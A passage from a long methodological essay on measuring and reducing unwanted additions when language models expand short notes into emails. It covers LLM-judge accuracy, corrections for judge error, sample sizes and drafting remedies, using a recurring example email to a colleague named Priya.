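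Edits also come only from the better drafts, because clinicians start from a blank reply when they find a draft hopeless, and email users generate another. An unused draft isn't necessarily bad, though, since the clinician may never have looked at it. Evaluators should therefore report rejected, regenerated and unused drafts separately from edited ones.

Text that people leave in is much harder to interpret, because a log looks the same whether the sender intended it, accepted it on reading it, didn't notice it, or noticed it and decided it wasn't worth changing. This is clearest with tone. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), which covers 200 consultations, clinicians most often edited orders, such as lab tests (40.0%), and symptoms (30.3%), and seldom edited the style of the language (7.2%). They may have been happy with the style or saved their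 effort for the facts. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study likewise left most of the model's paragraphs unchanged, though most of the writers didn't want the effect on readers.

If senders edit fewer drafts this year than last year, the drafts may have improved, or the senders may have stopped reading them closely. Both can happen together, because people who rarely find mistakes have less reason to look for them. Edit rates will probably become less informative as models improve, unless someone also measures how many known errors the same reviewers catch.

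## How far to trust the people and models that score drafts

An edit log can't show how many unwanted additions a sender overlooked, so someone has to read a sample of drafts and count them. The scorer may be the sender, a paid annotator or a language model, and all of them make mistakes. The usual measure of those mistakes is how often the scorer agrees with a trusted person, but that figure can be very misleading when unwanted additions are rare.

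*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives an example with 100 AI-written medical records, five of them unsafe because they don't preserve an instruction about emergency care. One judge misses all five and another catches them but raises five false alarms, so both agree with clinicians on 95 of the 100 records. A judge of expanded emails that never noticed an added promise could agree with human reviewers just as often if few drafts contained one.

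*Sensitivity* and *specificity* distinguish such judges. Sensitivity is the share of drafts with a given problem that the scorer flags, and specificity is the share of drafts without the problem that it doesn't flag. The judge that misses everything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, while the one with five false alarms has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 90/95, or about 0.95. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting the rates of missed problems and false alarms for each checklist item as well as overall. It also warns that reliability statistics calculated without human labels describe the test material and the checklist rather than the judge.

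The human labels need checking too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists agreed only slightly to fairly on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful, so the auditor's accuracy depended on whose opinion counted as correct. Even the specialists on the data-to-text benchmark often marked different additions in the same text. Some of these differences are mistakes. If two annotators disagree about whether the notes to Priya mention Wednesday, one of them has misread the notes, and they should find out who. But reasonable people can differ on whether "I am sorry to say" is a courtesy, and an evaluator should report that disagreement rather than settle it by vote.

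### Marking the exact words

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, compared six language models with people at marking spans, the exact words in a text that contain a problem, and categorizing them. The tasks were finding errors in prose written from data, errors in translations, and propaganda techniques in news articles. For the data task, the researchers hired crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test that nearly four in five candidates failed.

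The strongest models agreed with the crowdworkers about as well as the crowdworkers agreed with each other. On propaganda, which has 18 categories, the best model scored 0.16 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Expert annotators had scored 0.31 with each other.

Agreement with people was a weak test, because the people were often wrong. The researchers checked 216 model annotations and then 108 crowdworker annotations, without knowing the source of each. They judged 49.5% of the models' annotations and 45.3% of the crowdworkers' fully correct. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the models, because half of their annotations came from the harder propaganda task, while all of the crowdworkers' came from the data task. Crowdworkers were also far more expensive, at about $500 per 1,000 texts compared with $3.60 for OpenAI's o3-mini. The model was faster too, taking 22 seconds per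 text instead of 129.

The models often found a real problem but chose the wrong category. They also flagged harmless rounding, misread some of the data, and treated subjective phrases such as "long-lasting usage" as factual errors. Detailed guidelines helped, but worked examples helped one model and hurt another. Kasner and colleagues also point out that marking spans doesn't suit a text's overall style or omissions, which leave no words to mark. The models date from early 2025 or earlier.

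*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) tested four somewhat newer models on translations and broke the results down by type of error. For additions, the F1 score was only 0.26 between human annotators and ranged from 0.11 to 0.21 between models and humans. For register errors (the wrong level of formality), it was 0.00 between humans and at most 0.02 for the models. Agreement was generally lower for rare categories, and additions are fairly rare in translations, so scorers may do better on expanded notes, where additions are common.

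In their results, about 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The human annotators and the models were both told to give such translations a zero. The annotators did, but the models gave high scores because the content was accurate. A model judge could likewise pass a draft with the right facts and the wrong tone.

### A census of AI-written medical records

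AI scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft its record. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and searched the resulting 565 records for errors. Scribes work from a whole conversation, not from notes, so their error rates don't carry over to expansion. The study is useful here for how it counted errors and how much the count depended on the method.

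Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read every record twelve times, looking for one known kind of error on each of the first eleven passes and for anything else on the twelfth. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked each of the 5,898 against the transcript, with instructions to reject any they could defensibly reject, and a third model settled disagreements. They upheld 618 findings, or roughly 265 distinct errors, since different passes often found the same one. At least one finding was upheld in 177 records (31.3%).

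Some of the errors resemble additions to expanded notes. A patient said a pain "started yesterday", and the record put its onset at "mid-morning on August 9, 2026". Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. A scribe recorded that the clinic had already performed an ECG that the patient still had to book, much as the draft to Priya reports steps that may not exist. When one patient's name was inaudible in the recording, a scribe called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Excluding invented identities and dates, some of which a patient's file might have prevented, 24.8% of records were affected.

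Models also fill gaps in written sources. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had small open models rephrase hospital records whose names and dates had been removed. The models sometimes made up new ones.

Two clinicians checked separate samples from the census. One, a physician among the researchers, upheld 20 of 21 findings, and the other, who was independent, upheld all 12. But the samples also contained 13 possible errors that the models had rejected, and the clinicians called all of them genuine too. Either the models were too strict, or clinicians accept almost any supposed error they are shown. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate these explanations. Anyone validating a scorer should therefore include some flags known to be false and see whether the human checkers reject them.

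### How the instructions change the count

Fox and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 of the possible errors, from 115 records, again under a lenient instruction. It now had to uphold any error, however minor, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors upheld | Records with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
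| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling ties | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient review upheld everything the full panel had upheld, plus 889 more. Much of this change is due to the model following instructions that set different tests. The effect is still far larger than most evaluators would expect from a prompt, and larger than the 26-point difference that the choice of rule made in *Beyond Literal Summarization*. GPT-5.5 also flagged about twice as many records as Claude Opus 5 under the same strict instruction. An error rate is therefore close to meaningless unless it is reported with the prompt and model that produced it.

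Strictness also changed which kinds of error were upheld. Across the census, the strict panel upheld 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses and measurements but only 4.5% of the suspected cases where a record presented a plan or possibility as done or definite. It is easier to check a number against a transcript than to judge whether a statement is too definite. Commitments added to emails are often changes in how definite a statement is, so a strict judge may well undercount them.

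Small changes to a prompt can alter how many texts a judge flags without making it better at telling faulty texts from correct ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper, Fox, Markham and colleagues took a prompt for finding errors in medical texts and added a request to check for completeness. The share of faulty texts the judge flagged rose from 87.8% to 96.8%, but the share of correct texts it flagged also rose, from 52.8% to 72.9%. When the researchers adjusted both versions to flag 10% of the correct texts, the two versions caught the same share of faulty ones.

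### Additions are easier to see than omissions

The companion paper is mainly about whether judges notice missing information. The researchers checked records against the transcripts, then made copies that each had a single flaw. They removed a fact from 293 copies and added or altered one in 202. They then tested eight judge designs, which differed in what the judge had to check, how it answered and how many times it ran. The main measure was how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the clean one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.50.

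The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones. Two designs run on a Gemini model showed the same gap. Fox and colleagues argue that omissions are harder to detect because, unlike additions, they give the judge no words to compare with the source. Asking for completeness, repeating the judgement and rewriting the prompt all failed to produce a usable detector.

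Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the record worked better. A pipeline that did this caught 24.6% of the records with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A single prompt that asked the model to follow the same procedure, and let it reason first, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods missed facts that the record repeated elsewhere.

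This is mostly good news for scoring expanded notes, where additions are the main concern. Measuring recall already involves looking for each point separately. That should be much easier than checking a consultation, because the notes to Priya contain four points, while the pipeline extracted about 39 facts per consultation.

The high scores for additions come from comparing a flawed record with its clean copy. Someone about to send an email has no clean copy to compare it with, so the scores don't show that a judge will catch most additions in practice. When one of the best designs judged single medical texts with errors labelled by physicians, it caught 51.3% of the faulty texts and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. It had no source to check the texts against, which made the task harder. The eight designs also had no room to reason before answering, so judges with more room may do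 better.

### Familiar additions and fluent text

A judge may accept "by Wednesday" because it would have written the same thing. Evidence for this bias is mixed, and none of it comes from expanded notes. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that judges favour their own output even when they score against a list of criteria. On a coding benchmark, the preference persisted among the texts each judge found most predictable, and it was strongest when a judge recognised the output as its own. On a health benchmark, the preference was barely visible among the most predictable texts.

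*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after accounting for the quality of the work and the severity of each judge. But the models in that experiment judged selections, which lack the habits of style that a judge might recognise in a draft. The judges did score identical work differently depending on whether it was labelled as their own. A sensible precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than the drafting tool and not to tell the judge which model wrote the draft.

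The evidence that judges are lenient towards fluent text is weaker. In comparisons between answers in different languages, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) measured a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and how surprising the text was to a language model. Judges therefore slightly preferred predictable text, but predictability is only a rough measure of fluency.

Like automated claim checkers, models that do other kinds of judging can be too strict. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a model judge marked down interpretations of what people had said because they included things "not explicitly stated", although human raters accepted the inferences. It gave top marks to other interpretations that stayed close to the original topic but explained little. The notes to Priya imply, but don't state, that the vendor's data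 caused the delay. If a draft stated this, such a judge might label the claim as added.

### Correcting the judge's count

If people have measured a judge's sensitivity and specificity on a sample, an evaluator can correct its count for all the other drafts. Let *θ* be the true share of drafts with an added promise, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *c* its specificity. The judge correctly flags a share *s* of the drafts with a promise and wrongly flags a share 1 − *c* of the rest, so the share it flags is

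*p* = *θs* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *c*).

Solving for *θ* gives the correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025):

*θ* = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and flags 20% of drafts. The corrected rate is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10/0.70, or about 14%. Out of 100 drafts, the judge flags about 11 of the 14 that contain a promise and about 9 of the 86 that don't. More than four in ten flags are therefore wrong, and the correction fixes the total without identifying which ones.

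Small errors in *c* can change the result substantially. If the specificity of 0.9 came from 180 drafts without an added promise, its 95% interval runs from 0.848 to 0.936. Those two values give corrected rates of about 7% and 18%. A full interval also has to allow for uncertainty in the sensitivity and the flagged share.

Comparisons between two drafting tools can mislead if the judge is more accurate on one than the other. Suppose both tools add a promise to 14% of drafts, but the judge's specificity is 0.9 for the first and 0.8 for the second, perhaps because the second writes more stock phrases that resemble promises. The judge will flag about 20% of the first tool's drafts and 29% of the second's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises measuring the judge's quality separately for each model, and treating a large difference as a strong warning against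 using one correction for both.

The formula applies to yes-or-no verdicts on whole drafts, but error counts may need different treatment. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a judge reported an average of 4.3 more errors per medical summary than an annotator upheld, but ranked the summaries in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.77). Such a judge can help choose which drafts to read first, but its totals are too high to report.

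### How many drafts to label

If people find an added promise in 20 of 200 drafts, the rate is 10%, and the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 15%. The calculation uses the Wilson interval, which works better than the simplest formula when rates are low. For an observed share *p̂* among *n* drafts, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

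If 5 of 50 drafts contained a promise, the interval for the true rate would run from 4% to 21%. With 80 of 800, it would run from 8% to 12%. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many drafts. Even if an addition appears in none of 200 drafts, its true rate could still be as high as 1.9%, which may be too high for an admission of legal liability.

These intervals assume that the drafts are independent, but drafts from the same sender are not. An evaluator should therefore resample whole senders when calculating the interval, as Fox and colleagues did with consultations. Their sample of 115 records gave an interval from 20.5% to 36.6%, and they warn that a sample that size can't distinguish two products ten percentage points apart.

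Sensitivity is harder still to measure because only drafts that contain the problem count. If 20 of 200 drafts contain an added promise and a judge catches 16 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 0.8, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.92. Evaluators can narrow this interval by including extra drafts that people have found to contain added promises, provided they leave these out when estimating how common such promises are. If they choose the extra drafts from those the judge has already flagged, they will overestimate its sensitivity.

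### A validation protocol

No one has validated a complete procedure for scoring expanded notes. The following order of work would avoid most of the problems above:

1. Write down what counts as an addition, how to split a draft into claims and how much inference to allow. Give the same rules to the people and the judge.
2. Draw a random sample of about 200 drafts from many senders. Soon after the model produces each draft, have its sender sort the added claims into meant, accepted and unwanted.
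3. Have two annotators label the same drafts against the notes, without seeing each other's answers, the sender's or the judge's.
4. Report the annotators' agreement separately for added facts, changes of tone, commitments and omissions. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) reports agreement between a judge and a physician in this way, and kappa ranged from 0.42 for misapplied medical terms to 0.76 for confident errors. An overall average would have hidden that difference. Correct plain mistakes, and keep a record of the disagreements that remain.
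5. Adjust the judge's prompt on one part of the sample and measure its sensitivity and specificity on the rest, again for each kind of addition. This separation matters because an automatically improved prompt in Fox and colleagues' study gained 5.2 points on the data used to select it and then did 2.3 points worse than the original on new data. Try a few rewordings of the final prompt as well, and report how far the results move.
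6. Run the judge on the remaining drafts with the same prompt and model version, and publish the corrected rate with its interval. Leave to people any kind of addition that the judge can't detect reliably, which will probably include tone. Repeat the labelling whenever the drafting model, the judge or the type of email changes.

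## Reducing additions without losing the benefit

The simplest way to remove the additions from the email to Priya is to write it without them:

> Priya, the Q3 report is late because of the vendor's data. The new date is Friday. I need your headcount numbers.

This version has 21 words, down from 71 in the model's draft. It contains four claim units, three stated and one inferable, so strict precision rises from 27% to 75% and lenient precision from 36% to 100%. Recall is still 4/4, and the severity score falls from 13 to 0. But the email is blunt. Its last sentence reads like an order, and Priya might wonder whether the sender is annoyed with her.

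A few words of courtesy fix much of that:

> Hi Priya, the Q3 report is late because of the vendor's data. The new date is Friday. Could you please send me your headcount numbers? Thank you.

This 27-word version scores the same as the blunt one because a greeting and thanks make no claims. "Could you please" is a little less insistent than the "need" in the notes, so even this version involves a choice of tone. It has no apology, explanation or reassurance, which the sender may have wanted help writing. To add them, a model would have to guess or ask the sender for more information.

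Each remedy below is therefore a hypothesis about how to remove the model's guesses while keeping its help. To test one, an evaluator would expand the same notes with and without it and compare the unwanted additions, the recall and the largest severity product. The evaluator would also measure how long the sender takes from the first note to the sent email.

### Telling the model to stay within the notes

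The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested one such sentence on two small models in November 2026. The models answered three-part questions about UK immigration, studying abroad and software, using reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Mohammadi wrote the material to invite guesses about the missing parts. For example, one version included the facts that visa applicants pay a health surcharge and that their families have the same entitlement to care, but left out what the surcharge pays for, so "Healthcare is then free" was a natural guess.

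Each model gave 150 responses with the material alone and 150 with an added instruction to answer only from the material and say when the material didn't cover part of the question. The table shows how often a judge model found unsupported claims. The main figures come from Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, and the figures in brackets come from the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Model and prompt | Uncovered parts answered anyway | Covered parts with an added claim |
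|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, default | 71% (85%) | 25% (56%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with the instruction | 0% (2%) | 2% (17%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, default | 90% (93%) | 26% (41%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with the instruction | 6% (9%) | 8% (19%) |

One sentence stopped nearly all of the gap-filling, but it also made the smaller model, Llama, leave out 7% of the parts that the material did cover. In an expansion, such omissions would lower recall.

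Most of the remaining errors made claims stronger than they were in the notes. "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5", much as "Friday" became "by end of day Friday" in the draft to Priya. These errors are hard to count. In a blind check of 30 parts from the runs with the instruction, Mohammadi agreed with the Haiku judge on 20 and the Sonnet judge on 22. The pilot had only 30 cases, and one person wrote the cases and scoring rules and did the hand labelling.

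The pilot tested question answering, and the same sentence may have less effect in an expansion prompt. A model answering a question can say that it doesn't know, which is a good answer, but a model writing an email to Priya can't tell her that the notes don't explain the vendor problem. The user has also asked for more text than the notes contain, which conflicts with an instruction to add nothing, and notes have no numbered parts to show where the gaps are. Kasner and Dušek's models made additions despite a similar restriction. Those models were older, but newer models also changed the meaning of essays when instructed to make minimal edits.

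An instruction to expand notes probably needs to specify which additions are allowed. It could allow a greeting and thanks but forbid reasons, dates, apologies and promises that aren't in the notes. Mohammadi's figures don't show how well this wording would work.

### Asking before writing

A model that lacks a fact can ask the user for it. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2025) presents ResQ, a system that does this for email replies. GPT-4o reads the incoming email and writes a few multiple-choice questions, such as whether the user will attend an event. The user picks or types answers, and the model uses them to write the reply.

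In a controlled experiment held remotely, 12 people in Japan answered six emails with ResQ, six by prompting a model, and six without AI. With ResQ they typed less than when prompting and reported a lower workload. They also scored higher on efficiency, but the study measured efficiency as characters in the final email per second, so padding a draft would raise the score. Separate evaluators rated how well the replies met the incoming email's demands at 5.88 out of 7 with ResQ, 5.68 with prompting and 5.19 without AI. Overall quality was significantly higher with ResQ than without AI, but the study doesn't show that it was higher than with prompting.

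However, participants felt less that they had written the reply, and less in control of its content, when they answered questions than when they wrote a prompt. In a five-day trial with people's own Gmail accounts, three of the eight people whose experience the researchers analysed said the same, and one of the three reported using expressions they normally wouldn't. Miura and colleagues couldn't read these emails for privacy reasons. It is plausible that questions keep a draft closer to what the sender meant, but nobody counted additions in either study.

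ResQ's task is also easier than expanding notes, because the incoming email shows what needs an answer. With notes, the model has to infer what the sender left out, and its questions can suggest details the sender hadn't considered. For example, "By when do you need the numbers: Tuesday or Wednesday?" would lead to a deadline in the email even if the sender had never wanted one. In the Gmail trial, a participant who would normally have written "I will attend, thank you" sent a fuller reply after answering the questions and was pleased with it. A study of unwanted additions would need to establish which of the extra details the participant had meant to include before seeing the questions.

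Deciding what to ask is a problem in its own right. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of asking question *a* after conversation *h* as

V(*a* | *h*) = E[max over *y* of E[U(*y*) | *h*, *a*, *o*]] − max over *y* of E[U(*y*) | *h*],

where *o* is the user's answer, *y* is a possible output and U(*y*) is how well it suits the user. The outer expectation averages over the answers the user might give. The value is therefore how much better the best output is likely to be with the answer than without it.

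A question is worth asking only if omitting the detail would matter. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the sender has a deadline in mind for Priya's numbers, that omitting it would lead to five minutes of chasing, and that inventing one would be worse. The best draft without asking then has no deadline and loses an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 minutes. Asking would save those two minutes, and the sender needs only a few seconds to answer. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the sender wants to explain the vendor problem, and that leaving the explanation out would lose half a minute. Asking would save an average of only six seconds, so the model might as well leave the explanation out.

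M R and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions, using image generation as the task. They took detailed descriptions of photographs and hid up to 15 details. The model questioned a simulated user and then wrote a final description, and they rewarded it for each hidden detail the description included. With one question for each hidden detail, the original model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained one 78.2%. Without questions, the original recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%. Training therefore improved the model's questions but not its guesses, which were usually wrong or missing. When the trained model chose when to stop asking, it stopped too early and recovered fewer details.

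Seventy-six people then tried both versions while writing prompts to recreate a photograph. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.81 questions rather than 4.90 and finished in 440 seconds rather than 534. Their final descriptions also gained about twice as much similarity to the photograph's full description, although both gains were small (0.035 and 0.018 in cosine similarity). However, each round of questions and answers was longer, at 267 words compared with 195.

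An exchange of 267 words is nearly four times as long as the model's draft to Priya. An email would need fewer questions, because a note about a late report has far fewer details than a photograph, but a person who types 40 words a minute could write the courteous version above themselves in about 40 seconds. Questions are more likely to be worth the effort when an email is long or a wrong guess would have serious consequences, as with the manager whose "price ok" became an acceptance. People in the image study also had a fixed target to look at, whereas someone writing notes may not have decided what they want.

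### Leaving the gaps visible

A model can also leave a gap open and show the sender where it is:

> Hi Priya, the Q3 report is late because of the vendor's data [what went wrong?]. The new date is Friday. Could you please send me your headcount numbers [by when?]? Thank you.

The sender can fill in or delete each bracket without answering questions first. The main risk is that the sender leaves a bracket in the email. That would be embarrassing, but Priya would recognise the mistake, which she couldn't do with an invented deadline. Like questions, brackets can prompt senders to add details they would have been happy to leave out.

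Ram and colleagues found that systems that appear alike often respond to different kinds of missing detail, and their categories suggest where placeholders belong. A model can choose the greeting itself. The sender can explain the vendor problem, so a bracket or a question suits it. The deadline is harder if the sender hasn't decided on one, and two or three alternatives might help more than a blank.

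Another option is to write the full draft and highlight whatever the notes don't support. This keeps the model's suggestions, which the sender may like, and makes clear that they came from the model. Ram and colleagues found that systems seldom trace jointly written intent back to the user or the model, and almost never separate tentative preferences from firm commitments. They identify this as a design gap, which doesn't show that marking additions works.

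Highlighting relies on the claim-by-claim check, so it repeats that check's errors. A checker that catches 80% of additions would miss one or two of the seven in the draft to Priya. The sender might trust the unmarked text and read it less closely, which is a particular danger because reviewers already miss many errors. Checkers also flag harmless paraphrases, and a draft covered in highlights doesn't show the sender where to look. Marking only dates, promises, admissions and offers would reduce the number of highlights.

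Tests of visible gaps also need a scorer that doesn't count the gaps as unsupported claims. Mohammadi scored 20 responses with RAGAS, a standard automatic measure of faithfulness. None got a perfect score, not even the five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims, partly because RAGAS counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. It might treat a bracketed question the same way.

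Drafting one sentence at a time gives the sender more chances to object, and people in a small pilot by Zindulka and colleagues mostly removed text at that stage. But the pilot had no comparison group, and a sender who approves whole sentences might still miss an addition like "by Wednesday". Miura and colleagues propose, but didn't test, letting users choose between suggestions of different sizes, from single words to whole messages, to restore some of their sense of authorship.

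### Tone settings learned from the user

Tone needs a different remedy, because a sender can't specify warmth by filling in a blank. *PersonaMail* has users describe the situation before the model writes, choosing from factors such as how well they know the recipient and who has more power. They can save these settings for similar emails. The system also records how they edit drafts and why, then offers the same changes later as one-click fixes, such as "remove the pleasantries" or "don't be so sappy".

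Sixteen people wrote a difficult email with Gemini and Gmail, then three related ones with PersonaMail, which used the same Gemini model. They rated Gemini's initial draft 4.31 out of 7 and PersonaMail's initial draft of the first related email 5.81. They also gave PersonaMail more input, 172 words compared with 112, so the improvement may come largely from the extra input.

| Average time | Gemini and Gmail | PersonaMail, first email | PersonaMail, later emails |
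|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the email | 6 min 2 s | 10 min 21 s | 4 min 18 s |
| Revising the draft | 9 min 22 s | 7 min 30 s | 4 min 37 s |
| Total | 15 min 24 s | 17 min 51 s | 8 min 55 s |

The saving on later emails is less certain than it looks. Everyone used Gemini and Gmail first, and only once, so the comparison is between a first attempt with one tool and a second or third attempt with the other. By then, participants were also more familiar with the kind of situation they were writing about. They rated their own emails, but no recipients did, and nobody counted added claims. The study shows that people preferred the drafts, but not that the tone came across as they intended.

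A tone setting can also introduce a factual claim. In one of the paper's examples, a user has to cancel dinner with a senior colleague, and the system's default "excuse strategy" is an unavoidable circumstance. A user who accepts it may think they are choosing a polite tone, but the email will give a reason that may be untrue. An evaluator should therefore recheck a draft's claims after any change of tone.

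Learning from the user has drawbacks besides the time it takes. *PersonaMail* warns that saved settings could reveal whom a user fears or wants to impress, and that the system could reinforce a habit such as apologising too much to senior colleagues. A sender who regularly apologises for things that aren't their fault might then get drafts that apologise automatically.

### Revising fewer times

People often ask for a friendlier version, then a shorter one, then a more formal one, and each rewrite can introduce another unintended change. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how this damage accumulates, using a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. The benchmark covers documents such as accounts, recipes and music notation from 52 professional fields.

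Each test pairs an edit with its reverse. For instance, a model splits an organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one in a new session. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference is damage. After ten pairs, or 20 interactions, the three strongest models tested had lost about 25% of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 80.9%, Claude 4.6 Opus 73.1% and GPT 5.4 71.5%. Newer models may do better, since scores for OpenAI's models had risen from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months.

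Models often completed a round trip almost perfectly and then lost 10 points or more in a later one. These large drops accounted for about 80% of the total loss. In the strongest models, the loss came mostly from altered rather than missing content, which is harder to catch because a reader is less likely to notice a changed figure than a missing paragraph.

These results apply only loosely to email. The documents were mostly 3,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the models also had to ignore 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of irrelevant material. On documents of about 1,000 tokens, roughly ten times as long as the email to Priya, GPT 5.4 scored 97.3% after two interactions and 91.4% after 20. The edits were also difficult reorganisations rather than requests for a warmer tone. Laban and colleagues measured damage to existing content, not unwanted additions.

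They do suggest that a sender shouldn't assume a new revision is safe because the last few were. If each pass had a 5% chance of altering a date or a promise, five passes would have a 23% chance of altering at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). The check against the notes therefore belongs after the final pass.

Repeated revision also creates a problem that DELEGATE-52 doesn't test. Once the invented deadline "by Wednesday" is in the draft, it becomes part of the source for the next revision, so a model told to stay within the source would keep it. A sender who wants a different tone can avoid this by changing the instruction and expanding the original notes again, although the new draft may contain new guesses. For a small change, editing by hand is safer.

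### Sending the notes

Sometimes it is better not to expand the notes at all. The sender could write "Priya: Q3 report late, vendor data. Friday now. Need your headcount nos." This takes no extra time, adds nothing and gives Priya 12 words to read instead of 71.

Long drafts burden recipients too, and some now use a model to shorten them again. Ryan Roslansky, the Microsoft executive in charge of Office and LinkedIn, called this a "doom loop", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft executive vice president bemoans employees sending him "AI slop"*. A Chinese report of the same remarks, IT之家's *微软高管示警* (2026), says that Roslansky received a document that a model had evidently written, had another model summarise it, and found nothing in the summary that prompted new thinking. This is one manager's anecdote, but the same could happen with the email to Priya. Her summary would probably resemble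 the original notes, perhaps with a Wednesday deadline that the sender never set.

Notes suit a close colleague who knows about the report and the vendor. They suit a customer or a new employee much less, because the recipient has to interpret phrases such as "Friday now". If Priya asks a model to explain the message, the sender won't see its guesses and can't correct them.

Precision doesn't measure that kind of misunderstanding, because the notes get a perfect score when compared with themselves. A fairer test would give each recipient either the notes, the courteous 27-word version or the model's draft, and ask when the report is coming, what they have to do and by when. The sender would answer the same questions in advance. The version whose readers come closest to the sender's answers has conveyed the most of what the sender meant, whatever its length.
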